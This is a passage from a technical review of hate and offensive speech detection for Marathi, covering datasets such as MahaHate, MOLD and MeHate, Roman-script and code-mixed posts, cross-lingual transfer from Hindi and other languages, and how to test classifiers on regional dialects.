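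Gokhale and colleagues conclude that the hatefulness of the pre-training text doesn't determine performance. That is reasonable for Marathi and consistent with their Hindi results, where pre-training on a million hateful tweets did worse than pre-training on a million random ones on both datasets. The practical benefit of tweet pre-training may be even smaller than the table suggests, because they used only half of MahaHate's training data after finding that all the models performed similarly with the full set.

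The classifier that selected the tweets was only 77% accurate when Gokhale and colleagues checked it against 2,000 randomly chosen tweets labelled by hand, far below the roughly 90% that such models reach on MahaHate's test set. They counted 739 of the 2,000 as hateful, so labelling every tweet harmless would have been 63% accurate. The classifier's most confident predictions were much more accurate, with 96% of the "hateful" ones correct, so the million tweets selected as hateful probably were hateful by MahaHate's broad definition.

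A recent study, *Robust Marathi Sentiment Analysis using Domain-Adaptive Pre-training and Data Augmentation Approaches*, found gains of a similar size. It combined pre-training on text from the target domain with back-translation, which creates paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back. Together, the two methods improved MahaBERT's results by 0.12% to 1.74%, depending on the domain.

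### Adding machine-labelled tweets

Another way to use unlabelled tweets is to label them with existing classifiers. Zampieri and colleagues did this in 2022 with 8,000 new tweets, which they released as SeMOLD. They labelled each tweet with three fine-tuned models (multilingual BERT, XLM-R and IndicBERT), then added a filtered subset to MOLD 2.0's training data and retrained the same models.

| Model | Offensive or not | Targeted or untargeted | Type of target |
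|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.82 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| XLM-R | 0.84 to 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| IndicBERT | 0.85 to 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.68 |

The extra tweets didn't improve offensive language detection. Zampieri and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at this task. Their filter may also be part of the reason. They kept tweets on which at least two of the three models agreed, but with only two possible labels, at least two of the three always agree. The filter therefore removed nothing, and every majority error went into the training data. A stricter rule, such as requiring all three models to agree with high confidence, would have been a better test.

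On the finer tasks, which had far fewer hand-labelled examples, every model improved by 0.02 or 0.03. The consistency is encouraging, but the test sets contain only 260 offensive tweets for the second task and 158 targeted ones for the third. The three models also learned from the same extra tweets, so the six improvements are not independent.

### Which baselines to run now

Most newer work on these corpora addresses other questions. *Leveraging Parameter Efficient Training Methods for Low Resource Text Classification* (2024) uses four-class MahaHate to study fine-tuning methods that need less compute. *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* (2024) compares fine-tuned MahaHate classifiers with large language models. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports the highest score for a BERT-type model, 0.984 for MahaTweetBERT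 on the HASOC 2022 test set, but that score comes from combined training data and needs separate scrutiny.

MahaBERT-v2 remains the usual choice for new Marathi classifiers, and *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) calls it the "de facto starting point". *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that researchers often choose a pre-trained model for hate speech arbitrarily and keep its default settings. To avoid this, a team can compare MahaBERT-v2 with XLM-R large and with logistic regression on character n-grams. It should fine-tune each neural model at least five times, report the mean and the range, and choose the settings on tweets held back from the training set, using the test set only at the end. If the fine-tuned models don't clearly outperform logistic regression, the team can use logistic regression, which runs on an ordinary computer and lets moderators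 see which pieces of text led to a flag.

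## Posts in Roman script and mixed Marathi-English

Researchers trained the main Marathi baselines on tweets in Devanagari, so the published scores give little idea of how well those models handle Marathi typed in Latin letters. In तू मूर्ख आहेस ("you are a fool"), the first word can be typed as *tu* or *too*, the second as *murkh*, *moorkh* or *murkha*, and the third as *ahes* or *aahes*, which makes 12 spellings of the insult. *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on generating Hindi song lyrics, counts 64 spellings of the Hindi sentence *ye jaruri hai* ("it is necessary"). Some spellings are also English words, such as *too* for तू and *to*, the usual spelling of तो ("he").

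A BERT-type tokeniser built purely from Devanagari text has no pieces made of Latin letters. It replaces every word it can't assemble from its pieces with the same unknown-word marker, so *tu murkh ahes* ("you are foolish") and *tu hushar ahes* ("you are clever") both become three identical markers, and no classifier could tell them apart. Real Marathi models do have Latin pieces, inherited from multilingual models, but few of these are likely to match Marathi words. *Murkh* might be split into *mur* and *kh*, and *moorkh* into *moor* and *kh*, with nothing to connect either spelling to मूर्ख.

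Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured this effect for the tokenisers of large language models, but not for BERT-type ones. GPT-4o's tokeniser used 2.14 tokens per word on 5,000 Roman-script Marathi posts, against 1.45 on similar Hindi-English posts. The tokeniser of Sarvam-1, an Indian model, is very efficient on Devanagari but used 2.92 tokens per word on the Marathi posts. On Marathi sentences that native speakers had romanised, Sarvam-1 used 1.75 times as many tokens as on the Devanagari originals, while GPT-4o used about the same number for both. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.94 for another Indian tokeniser.

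Latin letters are probably less of a problem than inconsistent spelling. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) compares BERT-type models pre-trained on native scripts with others pre-trained on text that a program had romanised uniformly. For Hindi, the romanised model averaged 80.7 across five tasks and the Devanagari model 81.0.

### What the Devanagari datasets leave out

Velankar and colleagues used only Devanagari search words for MahaHate because they were not concerned with Roman or code-mixed text, so an insult typed entirely in Roman script had almost no chance of entering the dataset. MOLD's rule against tweets with four or more non-Marathi words probably had little effect, because Gaikwad and colleagues dropped only 48 of the tweets they collected. Either the searches returned few heavily mixed tweets or the annotators seldom applied the rule.

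Marathi posts in Roman script or mixed with English are common. For the *My Boli* project, the L3Cube group collected 7.6 million comments from 200 Marathi YouTube channels. Removing English comments and those with more than 80% Devanagari words left 2.28 million, or 30%. This may be a slight overestimate, because neither filter removes Hindi typed in Roman script. Romanised languages are hard to tell apart automatically. In *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) report that the best previous F1 score for identifying 20 of them was 74.7%.

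### The My Boli corpus and MeHate

L3Cube built the Roman-script half of its pre-training corpus from three sources:

| Source | Sentences |
|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 2,277,108 |
| Devanagari tweets that a program converted to Latin letters | 1,685,233 |
| Tweets found by searching for common Marathi words | 1,037,659 |

The group then added a Devanagari version of each of the five million sentences, which brought the total to 10 million. People typed only about 3.3 million of those five million in Latin letters. L3Cube uses "code-mixed" broadly, so the corpus includes posts entirely in Marathi as well as posts mixed with English. The search words came mainly from the western Maharashtra dialect.

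L3Cube chose tweets to label at random from the million or so, half from before 2013 and half from after. Four annotators labelled the tweets for hatefulness and sentiment, and each word for its language. Of about 12,000 tweets, 1,384 were hateful. MeHate consists of these and an equal number of non-hateful tweets, 2,768 in all, though L3Cube also released the full set.

The hateful share, about 11.5%, is far above the 1.7% that *HateDay* found in India, mainly because the definitions differ. L3Cube counted insults, mockery, abuse, intimidation and threats as hateful regardless of target, so MeHate's label is closer to offensive language than to hate speech. L3Cube also kept 4,000 tweets of each sentiment (positive, neutral and negative), which probably changed the hateful share. The sample is much closer to random than MahaHate's, but it doesn't measure prevalence.

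The annotators' kappa of 0.86 is high, but the paper doesn't specify whether it is for the hate, sentiment or language labels. The paper also doesn't explain how L3Cube applied Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people, to four annotators.

L3Cube took five existing models, trained each further on the corpus, and fine-tuned both versions on MeHate. These are the macro-F1 scores:

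| Starting model | Script of the extra text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | Roman | 62.0 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa (English) | Roman | 66.1 | 77.9 |
| Multilingual BERT | Both | 66.8 | 77.4 |
| XLM-R | Both | 64.7 | 78.1 |
| MuRIL | Both | 67.9 | 78.3 |

MahaTweetBERT scored 63.2, lower than the English RoBERTa, even though its pre-training included 40 million Marathi tweets. It is based on MuRIL, whose pre-training included romanised text, and the later training on Devanagari may have made it worse at processing Latin spellings. A version of MuRIL that another team had adapted to abusive mixed Marathi scored 67.7, no better than the original.

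MeHate's 80:10:10 split leaves only about 277 tweets for testing, half of them hateful, so each score has a margin of error of about five points either way. The gains of 10 to 13 points are probably real, but the four best models are less than one point apart, a difference of about three tweets. It is also unclear whether adding Devanagari text helped, because the Roman-only and two-script models had different starting points.

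The gains may be somewhat inflated. L3Cube drew the MeHate tweets from the same 1,037,659 tweets that it used for pre-training, and it doesn't mention removing the test tweets. The adapted models had therefore probably trained on the text of the test tweets, though not their labels. Testing on new tweets would give a fairer comparison.

### Converting posts to Devanagari

Transliteration, which converts Roman-script words to Devanagari, would let a team use MahaBERT and MahaHate without labeling new data. The program first has to identify the English words. It then has to guess which Devanagari letters the writer meant, because a Latin *t*, for example, can stand for either त or ट.

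Sharma, Kabra and Jain (2021), in *Ceasing hate with MoH*, tested two ways of converting Roman-script Hindi to Devanagari in Hindi-English posts. Their own method looks up each word in a list of 72,635 Roman and Devanagari pairs, taken from song lyrics, crowdsourced spellings and a list of swear words. If a word isn't in the list, the program uses the closest entry, provided the two spellings are more than 70% similar. It matches *namste* to *namaste* ("hello"), which is 86% similar, but leaves the name *Tom* unchanged because it is only 67% similar to *tum* ("you").

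The alternative was Indic-Trans, which converts words letter by letter. It turned *haramkor*, a variant of the insult *haramkhor*, into हर्मकोर, which isn't a word, while the list gave the correct हरामखोर. These are the F1 scores for the two classes in a set of 4,575 tweets, all with MuRIL as the classifier:

| Conversion | F1, first class | F1, second class |
|---|---|---|
| Indic-Trans for every word | 0.65 | 0.73 |
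| Word list for swear words, Indic-Trans for the rest | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| The same, with English words left alone | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Word list for all Hindi words, English left alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving English words in Latin letters. But Sharma, Kabra and Jain didn't run MuRIL on the unconverted tweets, so the table can't show whether conversion helped. For simpler classifiers, where they did compare the two, the gains were small. Logistic regression's score rose from 0.63 to 0.65 with word features and from 0.61 to 0.63 with character features.

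The evidence from Tamil is even weaker. Vasantharajan and Thayasivam (2021), in *Towards Offensive Language Identification for Tamil Code-Mixed YouTube Comments and Posts*, translated English words into Tamil and transliterated the rest, but they also reported no score without this conversion. Their best model had a weighted F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the winner of the competition for which the data was compiled. Their XLM-R model scored 0.611, the same as labelling every comment "not offensive" would score. They acknowledged that translating a fully English comment word by word can distort its meaning.

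Better transliteration tools are now available. *Beyond Specialization* (2025) tested 100 common words from each of ten Indian languages, with deliberate misspellings, and found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o transliterated them more accurately than IndicXlit, a program built for the task. But *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of work on mixed-language text and speech, still found conflicting evidence on whether to transliterate or translate.

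### Pre-training on mixed text

Further pre-training avoids these conversion errors because the model learns from the spellings people use. Mazumder and Anil call it the stronger method where a large mixed corpus exists, and *My Boli* introduced one for Marathi. Hindi-English research also supports this method. *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification* (Jagdale, Khade and colleagues, 2024) found that HingBERT models, pre-trained on mixed posts, detected hate speech better than standard BERT models.

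Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, examined what this training changes inside a model. They assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and mixed Hindi-English in Latin letters. For each sentence, they checked whether the model's vector was closer to the vector of its counterpart than to those of ten unrelated sentences. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. These are the success rates, averaged over both directions:

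| Model | English and mixed | English and Hindi | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 49% | 54% | 33% |
| After training on Roman-script mixed text | 62% | 33% | 27% |
| After training on mixed text in both scripts | 64% | 51% | 49% |

Training on Roman-script text alone brought mixed posts closer to English but weakened the link between English and Devanagari Hindi. Including Devanagari text preserved most of that link and also brought mixed posts much closer to Hindi. This is a good reason to prefer L3Cube's two-script models for a classifier that has to handle Marathi posts in both scripts, even though MeHate can't show a difference between the models.

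Mazumder and colleagues also found that the models gave English words more weight than Hindi ones in mixed sentences. If the same is true of Marathi, a classifier could miss a Marathi insult in a mostly English post. Further training to make the models represent the three versions of each sentence more similarly raised a measure of cross-lingual consistency in hate detection from 0.52 to 0.60 for multilingual BERT and from 0.63 to 0.67 for XLM-R. A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate, since it can make the same mistake in every language.

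### Character and sound features

Character n-grams can be used without a converter or a mixed corpus. They handle variant spellings better than whole words do, and this advantage should carry over to Latin letters. For example, seven of the 15 n-grams in *murkh*, including *rkh*, also occur in the variant spelling *moorkh*.

Character features did not consistently outperform word features in the experiments by Sharma, Kabra and Jain. On one set of unconverted tweets, the best classifier with character features scored 0.75 and the best with word features 0.69. On another, word features were slightly ahead, at 0.64 against 0.62. L3Cube did not test an n-gram classifier on MeHate, so it isn't known how close a system like Bestgen's could come to the 78.3.

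Another option is to represent words by their sound. *Haan*, *haa* and *ha* are all spellings of the Hindi for "yes". *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) describes versions of BERT and RoBERTa pre-trained with sound-based features. These versions classified mixed Hindi-English and Bengali-English posts better than the standard models did, and lost less accuracy when the researchers altered spellings.

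### Training on both scripts

A team that already has labelled Devanagari posts can romanise them, keep the labels, and train on both versions. The best test of this comes from Bangla. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, sorted 10,245 chatbot prompts into four levels of risk and produced three versions of each: Bangla script, Latin letters, and a mixed version with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. They fine-tuned MuRIL on each version separately, then on all three together. These are the macro-F1 scores:

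| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A MuRIL classifier trained only on Bangla script lost more than half its score when the same prompts were written in Roman script, even though MuRIL's pre-training had included romanised text. Training on all three versions of the prompts almost closed the gap without lowering the score on Bangla script. A classifier trained only on MahaHate could well fail in the same way on Marathi in Roman script.

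The improvement would probably be smaller on real posts. A language model produced all the romanised prompts used for training and testing, so their spelling is likely to be more regular than in text people type. The task was also to judge requests to a chatbot rather than social-media posts.

How a team romanises its training data therefore matters. The fixed scheme in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives every Devanagari word one spelling, so training data produced with it would not include variants such as *ahe* and *aahe*. Benton and colleagues instead generated training text with natural spelling variation. Their simple linear classifier identified romanised languages with an F1 of 85.4%, almost 11 points above the earlier neural model. For Hindi, *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes using Gemini to produce 150,000 samples in the style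 of casual messages.

Labelled data in the separate languages also helps to classify mixed posts. Mazumder and Anil cite a study in which a classifier trained on Hindi and English hate speech data scored an F1 of 0.60 on mixed posts. Adding mixed examples to the training data raised this only to 0.63.

For Marathi, the most promising way to combine these methods is to fine-tune one of L3Cube's two-script models on MahaHate and MeHate, plus a romanised copy of MahaHate with varied spellings. MahaHate's three abusive classes would have to be merged into one to match MeHate's broad "hateful" label. The original and romanised versions of a tweet must either both be in the training data or both be in the test data, and the test posts in Latin letters should be ones that people typed that way.

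The team should also test posts that use both scripts. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of test cases for Hindi, includes Roman-script sentences with the slur in Devanagari, and the reverse. Marathi versions of these tests would show whether a writer could get past the classifier by switching script for a single word.

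## Extending a classifier to other Indian languages and to dialects

A team with no labelled posts in one language can train a classifier on labelled posts in another, a method called cross-lingual transfer. It relies on multilingual models such as XLM-R, which was trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages and tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever the language. A classifier trained on Hindi insults can therefore recognise some Marathi insults too.

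### Borrowing labels from Hindi, Bengali and English

Gaikwad and colleagues tested this on MOLD in 2021, using the larger version of XLM-R:

1. They fine-tuned the model on labelled posts in another language, such as Hindi.
2. For the zero-shot test, they ran this classifier on MOLD's 625 test tweets without training it on any Marathi labels.
3. For full transfer, they kept the weights from step 1, including those of the output layer, and continued training on MOLD's 1,874 training tweets.

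In step 3, the output layer starts from weights that already separate offensive posts from harmless ones in another language, instead of from random weights. This works only if both datasets have the same classes, so the team had to reduce the three Bengali classes to two.

These are the macro-F1 scores on the Marathi test set:

| Borrowed labels | Posts | Platform | No Marathi labels | With Marathi labels |
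|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.910 |
| Hindi (HASOC 2019) | 8,000 | Twitter | 0.840 | 0.940 |
| Bengali (TRAC) | 4,000 | Facebook | 0.812 | 0.935 |
| English (SOLID) | 120,758 | Twitter | 0.795 | 0.932 |
| English (OLID) | 14,100 | Twitter | 0.785 | 0.930 |

The zero-shot scores are high for a classifier trained without Marathi labels. XLM-R trained only on Hindi labels scored 0.840, the same as an LSTM trained on MOLD, though Bestgen's character n-grams scored slightly higher. Adding the Marathi labels raised every score by at least 0.10, so labels from another language are a poor substitute for even 1,874 labelled Marathi tweets.

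Gaikwad and colleagues also took the classifiers trained on other languages and retrained them on 100 Marathi tweets, then 200, 300 and so on. The classifier first trained on Hindi performed best at every size.

### Do related languages help more?

Gaikwad and colleagues concluded that transfer works better between closely related languages. Hindi and Bengali, which are Indo-Aryan like Marathi, both did better than English in both columns of the table, but the datasets also differ in ways other than language.

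Dataset size can't explain the lead of Hindi and Bengali, whose datasets are the smallest. More English data also made little difference. SOLID has over eight times as many tweets as OLID, but training on it instead of OLID raised the score by only 0.010 without Marathi labels and 0.002 with them. However, models labelled SOLID's tweets, and the team kept only those labelled with high confidence, so the same number of tweets labelled by people might have helped more.

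The labels should have favoured English, because MOLD's annotators followed OLID's scheme. Bengali had the least suitable data, with labels for aggression instead of offensiveness and posts from Facebook instead of Twitter. It is also written in a different script from Marathi. Bengali still beat English, which is the best evidence in the table for an effect of relatedness, although its zero-shot lead over SOLID was only about 11 test tweets.

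The effect of a shared country is harder to separate from that of a related language. Indian users are likely to write about the same politicians, parties, religions and castes in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and some insults, such as *haramkhor*, occur in both Hindi and Marathi. Gaikwad and colleagues mention shared culture as a likely reason for the result. They proposed testing transfer from Tamil and Telugu, which are widely spoken in India but belong to the unrelated Dravidian family. Another test would use the English tweets from HASOC 2021, which are mostly about Indian events. If training on those worked as well as training on Hindi tweets, shared topics would matter more than related grammar and vocabulary.

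Chance is more likely to explain Hindi's lead over OLID in the scores with Marathi labels than in the zero-shot scores. With Marathi labels, the lead is 0.010, or about seven tweets. The zero-shot lead is 0.054, or about 35 tweets, which is unlikely to be luck in the choice of test tweets.

### The same method in a competition

WLV-RIT's winning Marathi entry at HASOC 2021, described in *Transformer Models for Offensive Language Identification in Marathi* (2021), used the same method, Hindi data and test set. According to Mandl and colleagues, the team also found Hindi a better starting point than English.

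WLV-RIT, however, scored 0.914, whereas Gaikwad and colleagues reported 0.940. The competition overview doesn't explain the difference, which amounts to about 15 tweets. Different settings or ordinary variation between training runs could be responsible. If scores for the same method can vary by 0.026, the 0.010 gap between Hindi and English is too small to interpret. The benefit of transfer is also uncertain, because XLM-R reached 0.910 on Marathi labels alone, and transfer from Hindi raised that by 0.030 in one paper and 0.004 in the other.

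Other results suggest that adding data from other languages helps modestly. Mandl and colleagues report that the runner-up's XLM-R did better than LaBSE when Hindi and Marathi data were combined, though LaBSE did better with Marathi data alone. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, adding Hindi and English data raised multilingual BERT's Marathi score by nearly 0.02.

Zampieri and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 on the larger MOLD 2.0, with Hindi data from HASOC 2020:

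| Model | Marathi only | English, then Marathi | Hindi, then Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| IndicBERT | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With all three models, transfer from Hindi scored only 0.01 higher than transfer from English, a difference of about five of the 510 test tweets. IndicBERT gained nothing from either language. Zampieri and colleagues suggest that this is because IndicBERT isn't cross-lingual, but that explanation is weak, since its pre-training covered 12 languages, including Hindi, Marathi and English. IndicBERT was also the best of the three models without transfer, so it may have had less to gain.

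For the finer tasks, the team used English data because it knew of no Hindi or Bengali dataset with equivalent labels. This raised XLM-R's score from 0.72 to 0.75 at telling targeted from untargeted insults. The gain at identifying the type of target is unclear because the paper gives two scores for XLM-R without transfer, 0.72 in the transfer table and 0.63 in another. With transfer, it scored 0.74. The "before" scores in the transfer table may have been copied by mistake, since they are identical to those for the targeted-or-untargeted task.

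A less closely related language with the right labels can therefore be more useful than a close relative without them. A team choosing between datasets can label about 200 posts in its own language and test which dataset gives the best results on them. A sample of that size can reveal only differences somewhat wider than the zero-shot gap between Hindi and English on MOLD, so a close result should count as a tie.

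### Data for other Indian languages

*Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (2022) noted that few studies had looked at zero-shot or few-shot transfer for abuse in Indian languages. Shared tasks have since added data for several smaller languages. Satapara, Madhu and colleagues (2023) describe a Gujarati task in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2023*, and Ghosh, Senapati and Pal describe tasks in Assamese, Bengali and Bodo in *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)*. For the other languages, the table relies on the 2026 survey by Kumar and colleagues, which lists datasets but not comparable scores.

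| Language | Dataset | Size | Best macro-F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | HASOC 2023 | 200 training and 1,196 test tweets | 0.849 | Satapara and colleagues |
| Assamese | HASOC 2023 | 5,045 comments | 0.735 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Bodo | HASOC 2023 | 2,099 comments | 0.857 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Bengali | HASOC 2023 | 1,601 comments | 0.770 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Bengali | Romim and colleagues, 2021 | 30,000 comments | Not listed | Kumar and colleagues |
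| Punjabi | UNITYAI-GUARD | 567,000 texts, including other languages | Not listed | Kumar and colleagues |
| Odia | ADIMA (speech only) | 11,775 recordings in ten languages | Not listed | Kumar and colleagues |
| Konkani | None listed | – | – | Kumar and colleagues |
| Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | MACD | 150,000 comments, including other languages | Not listed | Kumar and colleagues |

The survey may have missed some datasets, so the Odia and Konkani rows don't prove that no text dataset exists. Two of its entries also cover 14 Indian languages without naming them. In 2022, Zampieri and colleagues planned to extend their work to Konkani, which is closely related to Marathi. MOLD's Marathi labels would be a natural choice for training a Konkani classifier, at least for posts in Devanagari.

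The Dravidian languages Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada also have datasets of posts that mix them with English, and shared tasks have continued. *Multilingual Hate Speech Classification in Memes Using OCR-Extracted Text and Visual Features*, by Rai, Goswami and colleagues, mentions a 2025 dataset of text and speech in Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, with categories that include political, religious and gender-based hate.

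The scores in the table don't show in which language hate speech is easiest to detect, because the datasets differ in many ways. The Bengali test set has only 320 comments, so its score has a margin of error of nearly 0.05. Agreement between annotators also varied, with a kappa of 0.81 for Bodo, 0.67 for Assamese and 0.54 for Bengali. In all three languages, Ghosh and colleagues' "hate" label covers profanity, political harassment and remarks about someone's fashion sense, so the scores reflect how well offensive language is detected in a very broad sense.

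### What the small languages show about transfer

Bodo is a useful test of the limits of transfer because it is written in Devanagari but is a Sino-Tibetan language, unrelated to Hindi or Marathi. A classifier built for Hindi will return a label for Bodo text even though it may have learned almost none of the words.

Bestgen's team, SATLab, used only character n-grams in all five languages of that year's competition and came first in Bodo with logistic regression. Another team's logistic regression on whole words scored 0.851, and the best XLM-R entry scored 0.848. The differences amount to a few comments out of 420, so n-grams weren't clearly better, but XLM-R's pre-training on 100 languages gave no visible advantage. In Bengali, where far more text is available for pre-training, SATLab came ninth with 0.671, 0.10 behind the winner.

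One team, Chetona, created extra training data by translating comments between Assamese, Bengali and Bodo. It came first in Assamese, fifth in Bodo and eighth in Bengali. Chetona also combined two classifiers, so the rankings don't show how much the translation helped. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* describes another way to use a neighbouring language, which is to fine-tune a Bengali BERT model on 4,000 labelled Assamese sentences.

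To encourage transfer from other languages, Satapara and colleagues supplied only 100 offensive and 100 harmless Gujarati tweets for training. A fine-tuned XLM-R large scored highest, with 0.849, followed by SATLab's n-gram system with 0.838 and another team's XLM-R system with 0.796. The organisers say that several teams used labelled data from other languages but don't say which teams, so it's unclear from the ranking how much this helped.

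To collect the tweets, the organisers also borrowed offensive words from a Sinhala dataset, machine-translated them into Gujarati, and kept 45 of the results. They then added Gujarati swear words from websites. This method is quick, but insults specific to Gujarati could come only from the websites. A team that starts a Konkani or Odia dataset this way should first ask native speakers to write their own list.

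The 2025 competition moved from text to memes in Hindi, Gujarati, Bengali and Bodo. Rai and colleagues extracted the words with optical character recognition, which worked better on Devanagari than on the Bengali and Gujarati scripts. Their system had macro-F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.83 on a test set held out from the training data, but on the competition leaderboard it scored 0.58 in Bodo, 0.54 in Hindi, 0.49 in Bengali and 0.34 in Gujarati. A team adapting a classifier to a new language should therefore be cautious about scores from its own split.

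### Which Marathi dialects the datasets miss

A classifier can also fail within a single language. Written Marathi is based largely on the speech of the Pune region, and several dialects differ from it considerably:

- Varhadi, spoken in Vidarbha in the east of Maharashtra
- Ahirani, spoken in Khandesh in the north
- Malvani, spoken on the southern Konkan coast
- the varieties of Marathwada, in the centre and south-east

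Some classifications treat Ahirani as a separate language and Malvani as a form of Konkani. But their speakers use the same platforms as other Marathi speakers and take part in the same politics and arguments, so a moderation tool for Maharashtra will receive text in both.

The differences affect very common words. Standard मला ("to me") is मले in Varhadi and माका in Malvani, and Ahirani has शे for आहे ("is"). Varhadi speakers also tend to pronounce ळ as य. If they write it that way, काळा ("black", sometimes an insult about skin colour) becomes काया, which means "body" in standard Marathi.

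MahaHate is the clearest example of a dataset that excludes dialect. Velankar and colleagues discarded more than 3,000 tweets as noisy, and they treated dialect as a kind of error by counting regional words as poor writing, along with frequent grammatical mistakes. They don't report how many tweets they removed for regional words alone, or which regions were involved.

A classifier trained on the remaining tweets may also learn to treat regional forms as a sign of abuse. The public figures who wrote MahaHate's harmless tweets probably used mostly standard Marathi, so any dialect that survived the cleaning is more likely to be in the abusive classes. The classifier could then flag harmless posts written in dialect.

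*My Boli* took its search words mainly from the western Maharashtra dialect, so MeHate's labelled tweets probably under-represent the other regions. The pre-training corpus may be more varied, because its YouTube comments came from whole channels rather than word searches. Pre-training may therefore have exposed the models to more dialect than the labelled examples did.

MOLD's 22 search terms were common curse words, so they were unlikely to find purely regional insults. Its annotators could also have rejected tweets containing dialect words as "non-Marathi", but they rejected few tweets overall.

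### What is known about the error rates

The papers on MOLD, MahaHate and MeHate report no scores by dialect, so they don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses on Varhadi or Malvani, or whether it would mainly miss abuse or flag harmless posts. MahaHate's test set can't be used to measure this, because it went through the same cleaning as the rest of the dataset.

A classifier could have high overall accuracy and still do badly on a small group of tweets. Suppose it is 91% accurate on the 25,000 tweets kept in MahaHate but only 70% accurate on the 3,000 discarded from it. Its accuracy on all 28,000 would still be 89%.

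Tests on speech provide some indirect evidence of how well a classifier extends to dialects. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) includes Haryanvi and Bhojpuri, which many people regard as dialects of Hindi. In its cross-lingual tests without examples from the target language, macro-F1 was 77.8 for Hindi, 77.4 for Haryanvi and 68.9 for Bhojpuri. It was 73.0 for Tamil, which is unrelated to Hindi. A classifier can thus perform as well on a regional variety as on the standard language, or much worse, and how closely the two are related doesn't reliably predict which. These figures are for recordings, where accent and sound quality also matter, so they can't be used to estimate performance on written Marathi.

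In the same experiments, 50 examples weren't enough to solve the problem. The score for Bhojpuri rose only to 69.3, and the score for Bengali fell from 76.3 to 74.2. However, this version of the system adapted only a projection layer, and fine-tuning a whole text model might make better use of dialect examples.

Human labels are another source of error. Mandl and colleagues warn that annotators' uneven knowledge of language variants can bias a dataset. An annotator from Pune might miss a Malvani insult or mistake a blunt but friendly Varhadi phrase for abuse. If the test labels contained such errors, a classifier that repeated them would be scored as correct.

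### Building a small dialect test set

A useful test needs a few hundred posts per dialect, and the quickest way to get them is to rewrite labelled tweets in the dialect. *BIDWESH* did this for three regional varieties of Bangla. For Marathi, a team could take 300 tweets from the test sets of MOLD or MahaHate and ask native speakers of Varhadi to rewrite each one as they would say it at home. A second speaker should check that the meaning and the strength of the insult haven't changed. The script should stay the same so that the test doesn't mix the effects of dialect and Roman spelling.

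The team then runs the classifier on both versions. Because each pair has the same topic and the same label, any difference in accuracy comes from the wording. Here is an invented result:

| | Dialect version correct | Dialect version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version correct | 225 | 45 |
| Standard version wrong | 15 | 15 |

The classifier is right on 270 standard tweets (90%) and 240 dialect tweets (80%). Only the pairs with different outcomes matter for the comparison. If b is the number correct only in the standard version, c the number correct only in dialect, and n the number of pairs, then:

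loss = (b − c) / n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The loss here is 30/300, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true loss is probably between 5 and 15 points. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the margin would be nearly 9 points, and the team could barely tell a serious loss from none.

Rewritten tweets have a weakness: they contain only what people said in standard Marathi, translated. They will lack insults, jokes and local targets that exist only in the dialect. The team therefore also needs a set of real posts, which it could collect as follows:

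1. Choose local news pages and YouTube channels in the region, and take comments from both heated and ordinary discussions. Ghosh and colleagues looked for contentious posts in this way.
2. Find further posts by searching for everyday dialect words, such as माका, and not for insults. This avoids a test set made up of the abuse that the team already knows about.
3. Have two speakers of the dialect label every post, using the same definitions as the classifier's training data. Otherwise a difference in definitions could look like a dialect error.
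4. Ask someone who speaks only standard Marathi to label the same posts separately. The disagreements show how often an outsider misreads the dialect, and which existing labels might be unreliable.
5. Report the share of abusive posts missed and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, separately for each dialect.

Offensive posts will be scarcer than harmless ones. If a third of the comments from heated discussions are offensive, the team would need to label about 450 comments to find 150 offensive ones. If the classifier missed 20% of those 150, the margin of error on that miss rate would be about 6 percentage points.

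Velankar and colleagues seem to have labelled the 3,000 noisy tweets before discarding them. If L3Cube still has those tweets, dialect speakers could pick out the regional ones and check their labels. The sample would be biased because the tweets were found mostly by searching for standard abusive words, but it would give a first estimate with little extra data collection.

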